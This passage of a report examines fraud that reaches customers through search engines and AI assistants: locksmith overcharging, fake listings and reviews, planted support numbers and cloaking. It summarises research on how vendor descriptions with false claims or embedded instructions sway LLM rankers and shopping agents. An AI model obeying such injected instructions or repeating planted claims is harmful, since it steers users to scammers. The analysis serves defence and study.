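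US federal prosecutors built fraud cases on the prices locksmiths quoted by phone. Riverfront Times' *Israeli Locksmith Ring Charged with Fraud; Group Operated in Missouri and Florida* reported that in 37 of 64 complaints about Dependable to Missouri's attorney general, customers said the locksmith had charged significantly more than the quote. *Locksmith Scammers Caught and Indicted* (2011) reproduces the announcement of a later, broader indictment of the owners. These were allegations. In a related trade, a machine repairman near Houston pleaded guilty in a mail fraud conspiracy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Local repairman sent to prison for defrauding customers*. The judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison and ordered him to repay $1,148,156.98.

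Complaint figures are rising but hard to interpret. The Master Locksmiths Association counted 242 reports of overcharging in 2021 and 402 in 2025. *Which? warns of locksmith 'bait-and-switch' traps* (Cavaglieri, December 2026) gives the association's newest figure, a 136% rise in the first half of 2026 compared with 2025. The BBC's film, released early in that half-year, may have prompted many people to report older cases. The association also has an interest in the subject because its members compete with the firms it warns about.

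Trading Standards Scotland gave Cham a far larger number, more than 7,000 "similar incidents" in the previous year. Scotland alone can hardly have had 17 times as many locksmith scams as the trade body recorded for the whole UK, so the number probably includes other rogue traders. Still, Richardson suspects "huge under-reporting", partly because people are embarrassed and partly because they think they have no grounds to complain once they have paid.

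Estimates of losses vary widely depending on who is counted. Citizens Advice, a British charity, found that 28% of people who had hired a trader for home repairs or improvements in the previous 18 months had a problem. Among those who had to pay extra, the median extra cost was £750, according to Gibson (2026), in *New Research on Impact of Rogue Traders*. These figures include poor work by honest builders. Reed (2026), in *Google News*, reported after a BBC investigation into networks of plumbers and electricians that Trading Standards put the average loss from a rogue call-out at about £10,000. One man in the investigation searched Google for a local electrician and paid £9,153 for an outdoor socket. An independent expert valued the job at £250 at most and said the trader had left it unsafe. An associate of the network told an undercover reporter that its workers handed over 60% of the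 money from every job, the same share as in Regensburg.

The quoted and final prices in the locksmith cases compare as follows:

| Job | Quoted | Charged | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car lockout, US (alleged) | $54 | up to $179 | 3.3 | *Federal Bust of Dependable Locksmith in Florida* |
| Flat, Shanghai | 150 yuan | 450 yuan | 3 | 羊城晚报 |
| Flat, Glasgow | about £100 | £500 | 5 | Cham |
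| House, Bolton | £49.95 (call-out) | £456 | 9 | Cavaglieri |
| BBC test, London | £40 | £376.80 | 9 | Ure |
| House, Somerset | from £39 (advert) | £726 | 19 | Cavaglieri |
| House, London | £49 | £2,802 | 57 | Ure |

Comparing the final bill with the bait price exaggerates the profit, because the bait price was often unrealistically low for the whole job. In Somerset, a reputable locksmith said he would have charged no more than £200. The customers paid £726, which is £526 more and just over three and a half times as much.

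### When a fake listing pays for itself

How much a fraudster must overcharge to profit from a fake listing depends on what the listing costs and how many jobs it brings in. Suppose the operator and the worker are one business, and the fair part of each bill just covers the cost of the job. The profit from a listing is then the number of days it stays online, times the calls per day, times the share of calls that become jobs, times the overcharge per job, minus the cost of the listing.

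| Variable | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the listing | $1,000 | Price Hu allegedly asked, with a website |
| Days online | 8.6 | Median before suspension, 2014–2015 |
| Calls a day | 1.3 | About 40 a month, as Hu allegedly advertised |
| Share of calls that become jobs | 30% | Guess |
| Excess charge per job | $300 | Guess, between the US and Somerset cases |

The listing brings in about 11 calls and 3.4 jobs, for an excess of $1,006, which is $6 more than it needs to break even. The narrow margin is an accident of the guesses, but it suggests that a bought listing with an ordinary lifespan is a marginal investment. The profit comes from listings that stay up longer. On the same assumptions, one that lasts 90 days earns about $10,500.

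Fraudsters who make their own listings profit much more, because phone numbers cost almost nothing and one rented mailbox can serve many listings. If a listing costs $50 to make, it earns that back in about ten hours.

Halving any of the four multiplied variables halves the takings, so the choice of defence depends on how much each one burdens the defender. Google could make listings more expensive to create, but honest plumbers would have to pay more too. It could remove fake listings sooner or rank them lower, but only after recognising them, and against $50 listings it would have to act within hours. Phone companies can cut off calls. The Bolton and Somerset invoices carried different company names but the same phone number, which a reseller shut down after Cavaglieri reported it. This took little effort and affected several trading names at once, though a replacement number is cheap.

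The excess charge is probably the easiest variable to change, because the defender doesn't need to know which listings are fake. The customer, or an AI agent comparing quotes, can ask for a written maximum that includes parts, labour and tax, and can refuse any drilling until the worker confirms that maximum at the door. This takes a few minutes. The limit has to be tight, since a $50 listing that lasts 8.6 days still breaks even on an excess of $15 per job. The customer also has to insist on it at the door, where, as Richardson said, most people pay because they feel intimidated.

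## Manipulated rankings, fake reviews and planted phone numbers

People who make fake listings promote them, usually with forged reviews and manipulated search rankings. Some fraudsters use a planted contact detail instead of a fake listing. This is a fraudster's phone number, address or link, published as if it were a real company's, and people call because of that company's reputation.

Honest businesses also put a lot of effort into getting seen, and a whole industry helps them do it.

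### Optimisation and manipulation

Search engine optimisation makes a website or listing easier for search engines to find. A plumber does it when she fills in her opening hours, names the towns she serves and puts her phone number in readable text, which also helps her customers. Agencies now sell the same service for AI answers under the name generative engine optimisation. Either becomes manipulation when the signals are false, for example when the plumber lists towns she doesn't serve.

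Many cases are less clear. A useful test is whether a search engine would still give a signal any weight if it could identify who made it and why. Opening hours pass because everyone already assumes the owner supplied them, but a glowing review by the owner's brother fails.

A firm might change its name on Google from Miller & Sons to Miller & Sons Emergency Plumber Boiler Repair. Every word may be true, and the change hardly deceives customers. But a name presumably helps a listing to rank because businesses normally choose their names for the shopfront, and Miller chose this one for the ranking, so it fails the test. A rival that really trades as Emergency Plumber Ltd passes and gets much the same advantage, which may seem unfair to Miller but isn't dishonest.

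If every firm on a "best locksmiths in Leeds" page has paid for its place, the page is an advertisement. It is honest if labelled as one, but without the label it implies that somebody compared the locksmiths when nobody did. Lists whose publishers earn a commission on each sale are harder to judge, because the publisher may have tested everything and still put the product with the highest commission first, and a reader can't tell. An AI model can make this worse by repeating the ranking without the word "sponsored".

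Incentivised reviews also vary in how misleading they are. A café that gives a free coffee for any review, good or bad, gets real customers' opinions, though slightly favourable ones. A seller who refunds the purchase only in return for five stars is buying a false signal. Many owners do something in between and ask only their satisfied customers to post. Each review is then true, but the average is misleading, and the average is much of the evidence available to a search engine or an AI agent. The practice is therefore a mild form of manipulation.

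These choices matter more when an AI system relies on very few sources. *How LLMs Amplify Brand Misconceptions & How to Address Them With GEO*, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, describes a company for which a single review was a source in 38% of 1,152 AI answers. The company considered asking for more reviews, which should make the answers more accurate if it asks all its customers but will just make them more flattering if it asks only the happy ones.

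### Links, hacked websites and cloaking

Search engines have treated links as recommendations since the late 1990s, when Google's founders published a method called PageRank. Each page has a score and passes most of it on, in equal parts, to the pages it links to. Its own score is a small fixed amount, which every page gets for existing, plus whatever arrives through links. For a web of N pages:

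score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/links(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, links(q) is the number of links on q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link from a page that many others link to therefore counts for far more than one from a page that no others link to.

The fixed amount is a weakness. If somebody makes 1,000 empty pages that each link only to his site, the site receives 85% of each page's fixed amount plus its own, giving it 851 times the score of a page with no incoming links. A set of links made to raise a ranking is called a link scheme, and people also buy and trade links for this purpose. Search companies have long discounted many such links, and they now use many other signals. Easily made links from new pages aren't worth much any more, so a place on a respected old website is valuable.

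Fraudsters often break into other organizations' websites to plant fake phone numbers. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes PDF files that scammers have hidden on the websites of universities, charities, religious institutions, museums and government bodies. Google's crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for its index, find the files, but the sites' administrators don't notice them. The security company ZeroFox (2025) found PDFs with fake customer service numbers on websites belonging to the University of Maryland and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator, among others. It also found matching text on Goodreads, a site for book lovers, which scammers don't need to hack because members can post their own text.

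An address ending in .edu or .gov shows who owns a website, but not who wrote each file on it. A system that ranks a file higher because of the site's reputation may therefore be promoting something written by an outsider.

Cloaking hides the manipulation from people. The web server checks who is requesting a page, then sends one version to crawlers and another to human visitors. A crawler might receive a helpful article about changing flights while a visitor lands on a fake booking site. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, attackers now use cloaking to feed AI crawlers false information that people never see. This undermines the standard advice to click through to the source, because the user finds a harmless page and may well assume that the AI read it more carefully than she did.

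### Fake reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) provides the best evidence on bought reviews. It covers Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The seller posts a product, a group member buys it and leaves a positive review, and the seller compensates the member. Research assistants went into these groups and recorded which products sellers were promoting and for how long (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021). The researchers then tracked the same products' ratings, reviews, prices, advertising and sales rank on Amazon. They knew which sellers were buying reviews, whereas outsiders usually have to guess which reviews are fake from their wording or timing.

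The groups included many kinds of products, some of which already had many reviews and high ratings. Products' average ratings and number of reviews rose significantly while sellers were buying reviews, but the rise didn't last. After sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products. He et al. concluded that sellers buy fake reviews mostly for low-quality products.

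Ratings fell when real customers arrived, which suggests that fake reviews weren't mainly a way for good new products to get their first few reviews because shoppers avoid anything with none.

The effect on sales is harder to isolate, because a seller who buys reviews may also cut the price or buy advertisements in the same week. The researchers therefore used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy that affected ratings for reasons unrelated to any one seller's plans. They found that manipulating a rating had a large causal effect on sales. Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) point out in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* that Amazon's search algorithm takes ratings into account, so fake reviews may increase sales partly by moving a product up the search results, as well as by persuading shoppers.

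The study can't show how common fake reviews are, because the researchers went looking for products with purchased reviews. Google's removal figures can't show this either. According to Samantaray, Google blocked or removed over 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion, so it rejected a little over a fifth of the combined total. But the rejected reviews include everything Google caught violating its policies, and those aren't necessarily fake. Like Google's count of fake listings, the figure also leaves out whatever the company missed.

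Some fake reviews are meant to harm a business. Samantaray describes a scam in which someone demands payment to remove fake one-star reviews. A competitor could post the same kind of reviews without asking for money, and push an honest locksmith down the ranking.

Fake reviews may affect sales quite differently for emergency locksmiths than for Amazon products. The short life of the boost from fake reviews matters less for a fake locksmith, because a typical fake listing needs good ratings for about a week, while a seller of phone chargers wants them for years.

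AI systems may also rely on reviews most when users are close to a decision. Seer Interactive's *THE SIGNAL* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 800,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Mode and Perplexity. Review sites supplied 3% of the citations when users were first exploring a subject and 23.5% as they neared a decision. Seer did this research with Trustpilot, a review site with a commercial interest in the result.

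### Planted phone numbers

In July, Marcia Hannon was trying to change flights for six travellers in their seventies and eighties flying from Boston to Geneva. Swiss International Air Lines had changed one flight, which left the group too little time to connect in Zurich. The phone number on their tickets was disconnected. In the chat queue on the airline's website, 47 people were ahead of her, and there were still 47 after more than an hour. She searched Google and called the number it displayed, and someone answered immediately.

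The man promised to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed Hannon a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, which she signed. American Express then notified her of a $4,500 charge from Whop, a digital marketplace unrelated to the airline. She hung up and reported the charge, and learned that American Express had already flagged and stopped it. Requiring her approval did not protect her, because she thought she was approving new tickets. Couch-Friedman, who tells the story, writes only that Google displayed the number, so it could have come from an AI answer or an ordinary search result.

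In September 2026 three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described automated campaigns that plant such phone numbers. They called the operation Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that the researchers' detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands. Most were airlines such as Delta and Lufthansa, travel platforms such as Airbnb, or banks such as Chase. Thousands of new malicious posts appeared every day on government and university websites and on social networks.

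According to NEWSru.co.il, the attackers also used PDFs, reviews and pages for invented support desks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, then sometimes gave the fraudster's number as the company's own. Someone who calls to change a ticket reaches a professional-sounding call centre, which offers to help but charges far more than the airline would or asks for their card details. The figure of 374 counts the brands that attackers targeted, not how many of those attacks got a false number into an AI answer or how many people called one.

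This kind of attack doesn't require access to the AI model, or even an instruction hidden in a page. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that scammers were planting false airline phone numbers on the public web without using prompt injection. Gizmodo reported that the numbers had appeared as answers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its type, though ZeroFox described something very similar in the same year.

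Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* reports that scammers also promoted false support numbers for the payment apps Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. Search engines' AI features sometimes listed these numbers as the place to report fraud, so a fraud victim who calls for help may reach another scammer.

Globes reported that cached copies of the posts, such as those on the Internet Archive, continue to supply false numbers to AI systems after the originals are deleted. A university can delete a PDF from its own server, but not from an archive or a search company's existing index.

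The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a language model's answers vary from one query to the next. The researchers also contacted some of the affected companies. Most replied that nobody had breached their systems, so they were neither able nor obliged to fix the problem.

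Google may still have another team working on the problem, even though it excluded it from its reward programme. OpenAI's reasoning is weaker, because a real attack will often fail to reproduce in a handful of attempts. If a scam number appeared in 5% of answers, it would reach 50 of every 1,000 people who asked, yet a tester who asked ten times would have a 60% chance of never seeing it. Measuring how often the false number appears takes many repeated queries.

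The companies have a point, since Lufthansa can't edit a university's website. But they also create some of the demand for planted numbers. Hannon searched for another number because the one on her ticket didn't work.

AI systems also give wrong phone numbers when no fraud is involved. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* tested seven AI models on 178 prompts about named brands. The models gave a phone number for 91% of the prompts, but only 64% matched the brand's customer service page. The true error rate is probably lower than the title's 36%, because even the least accurate model, ChatGPT, scored 68%, which is above the supposed average. The 64% is probably a share of all prompts, including those that got no number. If so, about three in ten of the numbers given were wrong, and many of these may have been out of date.

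Third-party sites such as GetHuman, a directory of customer service contacts, made up 59% of the sources cited in that test. A fraudster may only need to get his number into a popular directory, rather than hack a university.

When an assistant places a call, the user also loses the last chance to check the number. The White Hatter's *When Your Voice Assistant Calls a Scammer* (2026) describes a person who asked Siri to call a bank and reached a scammer. The usual advice on bank fraud is to hang up on anyone who calls you and contact the bank yourself, but this single anecdote suggests that people who do so through an assistant can still reach a scammer.

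### Fake shops in chatbot answers

A fraudster with a fake online shop needs only to get its link into an AI assistant's answer. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It asked for the best websites to buy from, alternative sellers, international delivery and regional sites. Antipov (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that two rounds of questions produced 6,795 answers, about 9% of which contained a risky site. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

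Podqi counted an answer as risky even when the chatbot named the site only to warn against it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. The chatbots therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all their answers. ChatGPT was the most cautious, with warnings in 24% of its risky answers. Perplexity once called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and said its goods were authentic.

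Podqi also defined risky sites broadly, including shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over later. Sometimes a chatbot made up a regional site for a brand that had none, which is dangerous but doesn't require anyone to manipulate the chatbot or its sources. The test therefore measures how often chatbots send shoppers somewhere unsafe, and fraudsters cause only part of that.

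The questions were also probably harder than most real shopping questions. Those about regional sites and international delivery produced risky addresses 16% of the time, but most people who want sandals just ask where to buy them. The problem was about half as common for large brands as for small ones. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within a month. The companies may have fixed something, or the answers may vary that much. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate.

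Podqi sells protection to brands that worry about fake shops, so it has a reason to choose questions likely to turn up such shops and to count them generously. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, has a similar interest. In June 2026 TechSpot's *PSA* reported Ask Silver's finding that ChatGPT's shopping results included clones of the websites of two British retailers, the shoe and bag brand Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm. Such clones copy a shop's design and offer discounts of up to 80%, then take the order, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details. The finding shows that ChatGPT has linked to these shops, but not how often.

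Anna Jones of Ask Silver blamed the Russell & Bromley clones partly on the firm's collapse in January 2026. The larger retailer Next absorbed the firm, and its official website disappeared while customers were still looking for it. It is easier to mislead customers with a fake page when the real site is gone. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dunelm is still trading and has its own website.

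Jones also suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT by getting false content into its data. A simpler explanation would be that ChatGPT retrieved the fake shops from the web, which requires no change to the model. Okpanachi reported in *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* that the shops later disappeared from ChatGPT's results. That fits retrieval better, since OpenAI can block a few web addresses much more easily than it can retrain a model.

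### Why agreement between pages can mean so little

AI systems can check a phone number by comparing several pages, and fraudsters have adapted to this. In the campaign that ZeroFox investigated, they wrote pages in the form of questions, placed them as PDFs on government and university websites, and repeated the content on sites that anyone can post to. ZeroFox concluded that the matching copies led language models to treat the numbers as credible.

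Several pages listing the same phone number are strong evidence that it is genuine only if the pages are independent. Suppose the odds are even that a number really belongs to an airline, and that a page is four times as likely to show the number if it is genuine as if it is false. One page showing the number raises the odds to 4 to 1. Five pages written independently by five people raise them to 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. But if one person wrote all five, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because he would have posted the other four whether or not the number was genuine. An agent that treats his pages as independent will put its chance of error below one in a thousand when it is really one in five.

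The true odds may be even worse, because an airline publishes its number on its own website and has no reason to put it in PDFs on a gambling regulator's website. Anyone who finds a supposed airline number in a dozen places like that should be more suspicious of it.

Honest writers also copy from each other, so ten pages can have a single origin without any fraud. For example, The Verge, Futurism and a Russian security site all carried the Podqi figures, which come from one test by one company.

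Counting sources properly wouldn't solve everything, because some sources are in a better position to know. A company, for example, is normally the best authority on its own address. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand that had an official FAQ page, and one detailed but false article about the brand on Medium, where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all gave the article more weight than the brand's own page, and repeated its false claims about who founded the company and where it was based. Ahrefs sells tools for search marketing, so it benefits when companies worry about this.

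False claims are easiest to spread when nobody else has written about the subject. Landymore recounts that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a claim that presumably no real champion had disputed. In a test by the marketing agency Fractl, six of nine AI models recommended an invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, consistently declined to recommend it. However, a model that recommends only firms it can confirm will also exclude real new businesses, such as a locksmith who opened last month and has hardly more presence on the web than an invented one.

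## Text written to sway an AI model's choice of vendor

A locksmith that gets onto an agent's list of candidates still has to be chosen from it. The agent chooses largely by reading about the candidates, and each vendor normally writes its own description. A vendor can use that description to make an honest case for itself, to mislead the model, or to give the model instructions.

### Four kinds of text

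A vendor who wants to win the comparison can write any of the following:

- True persuasive copy presents real facts favourably. A locksmith might mention that she opens most doors without drilling, if she does.
- False claims include invented licences, awards and testimonials.
- Instructions address the model instead of the customer and tell it to put this vendor first. They are a form of prompt injection.
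- Optimised strings come from a program that tries many sequences of words or characters and keeps whatever raises the vendor's rank. The result may be gibberish.

Persuasive copy and false claims work on people as well as models, while instructions and gibberish work only on models and would probably make a person who noticed them trust the vendor less.

These categories overlap in practice. A vendor can take a false claim that would also fool a person and put it where normally only software reads it, such as the text description attached to an image. Text produced by optimisation can also look like ordinary advertising, because some programs search only for readable sentences.

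### The ranking problem

Researchers usually treat the choice as a ranking problem. A language model is given a query, such as a request for a locksmith, and a set of candidates, each with a name and a description. It reads the descriptions and ranks the candidates. The attacker owns one candidate, can change only its description, and succeeds if it ranks in the top k. The value of k is 1 for an agent that books on its own, since only the top candidate gets the job, and 3 for an assistant that suggests three locksmiths.

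A common measure of partial success is the normalised rank gain:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (n − 1)

A candidate that moves from last to first scores 1, and one that doesn't move scores 0. In a list of ten, moving one place changes the score by about 0.11.

In influential early work from 2024, Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju added computer-optimised text to a product page so that a language model would make the product its top recommendation. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, note that such text could reliably raise a product's rank even when it was unreadable. Other researchers then used language models to write more fluent text, and some tried plain instructions.

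Each team tested its method in its own way, so nobody could tell which worked best. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, put 15 methods through the same test. They used 83 lists, mostly of products, and let each of the 729 items take a turn as the attacker's. The results for their main ranker, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, were as follows:

| How the text was made | Average gain | Items moved to first place |
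|---|---|---|
| Strings optimised with access to the ranker's internal weights | 0.01–0.03 | 0–10% |
| A persuasive addition that a model wrote in one attempt | 0.05 | 7% |
| A model's rewrite in a set style (best six of ten styles) | 0.08–0.13 | 9–22% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback from the ranker | 0.18 | 22–24% |

Even the best method raised items by an average of only about one and a half places in a list of ten. Results varied widely, though, and the same method moved nearly a quarter of the items to first place.

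The attackers with the most access did worst. They used the ranker's internal weights to optimise strings of gibberish, but they tuned each string to one wording of the ranking request, and the test used another. Someone promoting a fake plumber would rarely know a platform's exact wording, let alone have its model's weights, so these strings are probably a minor threat to booking agents. The most effective method only involved submitting lists and seeing the resulting ranks. A fraudster can do something similar by repeatedly asking a public assistant the same question.

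Nimase and colleagues describe the set-style rewrites as "white-hat", meaning legitimate. That label is generous for some of them, because a model that has to add statistics or quotations to a product description may well invent them.

The benchmark also gives a reason to distrust the figures in older papers. StealthRank, an earlier method, had an average gain of 0.25 under its creators' own evaluation script, but only 0.05 when Nimase and colleagues ran the same texts through the benchmark. The two scripts formatted and worded the request differently and handled the order of products differently. Nimase and colleagues didn't work out which difference mattered most.

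They also tried to catch the edits with a language model judge, set to flag 6% of untouched descriptions. It flagged 76% of descriptions with added quotations, but only 31% of those that combined all the rewriting styles. A stricter filter would catch more edited descriptions but also reject more honest vendors.

### Instructions to the model

An instruction takes much less work to write than an optimised string. To test how well instructions work, Yin and colleagues gave language models a search query and several passages, and recorded which passage each model judged most relevant. They then added an instruction to a passage the model had rejected and asked again. The instruction either ordered the model to pick that passage or redefined relevance so that the passage would qualify.

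When choosing among four passages, GPT-4.1-mini switched to the doctored one 97.5% of the time after a direct order and 99.98% after a redefinition. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. In comparisons of two passages, the redefinition swayed a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters in 3% of cases and one with 14 billion in 98%. Larger models are usually better at following instructions, which may include ones they should ignore. Exceptions to the pattern were the smallest Qwen3 model, which was swayed in 75% of cases, and Flan-T5, an older family with a different architecture, which averaged about 3% across both kinds of instruction.

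Instructions also tended to work better in short passages, perhaps because there was less other text to weaken their effect. Business descriptions are often short, so an instruction placed in one could work well.

In a second experiment, the researchers put instructions into every irrelevant passage among a hundred search results. Ranking quality fell by more than half on average, often below that of a simple keyword search. The researchers concede that a real attacker could seldom edit so many pages or know which ones were irrelevant. That limitation doesn't affect the near-perfect success rates, which came from editing a single passage. But the models in those tests were only ranking web passages, and a commercial assistant may have defences they lacked.

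### One false page among many

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, used newer models and a task closer to hiring a business. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for the best restaurants, hotels, vegan pizzerias and wildlife tours in particular cities. They saved the web pages each model found, edited one page, and gave the model the whole set again in the same order. Another model wrote the edits. In each trial, it used one fixed technique and had up to 20 attempts to get a chosen business ranked first, seeing the tested model's answer after each one.

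It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. Chance doesn't explain this, because the chosen business never came first in 160 runs with the original pages. When the researchers replayed the winning edits in fresh sessions, the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

The overall success rate of 50% slightly overstates how well the attacks work. For the hotels and pizzerias, Caville and colleagues tested only eight techniques, chosen because they had done well on the other two questions. Across all 23 techniques, the success rate was 43%.

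Among edits to a page's visible text, false claims such as an invented editors' ranking reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions did so in only 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes warned the user that someone had embedded an instruction in a page, and named the page. Neither model reliably recognised the false claims as manipulation, since a made-up ranking looks much like the many real ones on the web.

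In one trial, text hidden in the links on a wildlife tour operator's own website promoted the operator to Sonnet. When the text offered only general praise, Sonnet mentioned the operator briefly at most. When it gave invented review figures and credited them to a well-known review site, Sonnet ranked the operator second and wrote that the company "markets itself as" top-rated, which at least hinted to users that the claim came from the company. Once the operator reached first place, Sonnet repeated the figures as fact, with no hint of their source.

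The attacker edited the business's own website only for the tour question, and edited independent blogs and guides that mentioned the business for the others. With all 23 techniques, the attacker succeeded in 16 of 46 trials on the tour site and 24 of 46 on the restaurant guides. One question of each type can't show that the kind of page caused the difference, but it is plausible that a model gives less weight to a vendor's praise of itself than to praise on someone else's site.

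Sonnet was also harder to sway. In the trials that used all the techniques, no first attempt worked on it, and only 26% of the trials had succeeded by the twentieth attempt. On the live web, a fraudster would have to wait after each edit for a search engine to fetch the page again, but could practice on saved copies, as the researchers did.

### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated the whole purchase, not just the ranking, with AI agents representing both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

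They let some businesses add one of five kinds of manipulation to their descriptions:

- Fake authority, such as awards and certificates the business had never received.
- Fake popularity, such as invented reviews and customer numbers.
- Fear, in the form of alarming claims about competitors.
- A basic instruction telling customers' agents always to choose this business.
- A stronger instruction, dressed up as an emergency alert that accused named rivals of crimes or health violations.

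Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though the emergency alert sometimes swayed Gemini in the restaurant market, where the manipulative business received an average of 1.6 out of a possible 3 payments. Instructions often diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to the manipulative business. Fake authority and popularity also swayed the two open models.

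The contrast between GPT-4.1's resistance and GPT-4.1-mini's near-total failure as a ranker may reflect differences in the models' size, their tasks and the instructions they faced. A model probably has no single failure rate against prompt injection.

The strong models' resistance to fake awards is also only limited reassurance. Bansal and colleagues told each customer's agent to find a business that offered particular items and amenities at the lowest price. An award has no bearing on whether a restaurant serves a certain dish, so a capable agent could ignore it. An invented licence would be more relevant to someone hiring a locksmith, because it bears directly on competence and honesty. The fake claims were also crude, with much of the text in capital letters. The subtler false claims in the SIREN experiment did well against a newer model.

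### The advantage of answering first

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order of search results affected which business the customers' agents chose. They gave the agents three identical businesses and changed only their order. The stronger models chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the last of the three 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more, and it affected every model. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. GPT-4.1 accepted later offers most often, but it still chose the first contractor to reply in 60% of cases and the third in 13%.

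Accepting the first offer hurts customers when a better one would have followed, and another of the team's experiments suggests that this happens. The team increased the number of search results from three to a hundred and measured the value customers got minus the price they paid. This fell by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 4% for GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

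This bias favours bait-and-switch operators, whose call centres can quote immediately without checking whether a locksmith is free, while an honest sole trader may be busy on another job. Marcia Hannon's experience with the fake airline number was similar, because the fraudsters answered at once while the real airline had 47 people waiting. An agent can reduce the bias by waiting for a set number of quotes before comparing them, but a customer locked out at midnight may not want it to wait long.

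### Position, badges and honest rewriting

Shopping agents have biases of their own. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed two rows of four products. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick a good product for a typical person, in categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews across 500 versions of each page, so they could measure how each one affected the agents' choices.

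They analysed the choices with a standard economic model, the conditional logit, in which every product j has an attractiveness score U:

probability of choosing j = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The sum runs over all eight products. A badge or a better position adds a fixed amount to U, which multiplies the product's odds by a fixed factor. With Gemini, for example, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raised them to 6.7 to 9, or a chance of about 43%. The table shows how several changes would affect a product that each agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the top row are calculated from the published coefficients in the same way.

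| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three agents treated advertising labels as a mild warning and the shop's endorsement as strong evidence. That is sensible as long as the shop awards its badges carefully, but the roofers who disappeared with a customer's £6,250 also had a platform badge, the "Google Guarantee".

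Ratings are more worrying because sellers can buy them. A batch of forged reviews could easily raise a product's rating by a tenth of a star, which would double the chance that GPT-4.1 chooses it.

The position effects had little to do with quality. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, while Claude favoured the two middle ones. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of product data didn't help either, because each model then favoured particular places in the list.

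Allouah and colleagues also tested persuasive copy that was supposed to be true. They showed a model the shop page and the competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no measurable effect, but about a quarter brought large gains, up to 23.6 points for a phone case. A seller with a good product and a dull description might reasonably welcome this, but for buyers it means that an agent's choice can depend a good deal on how a description is worded.

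### Newer models

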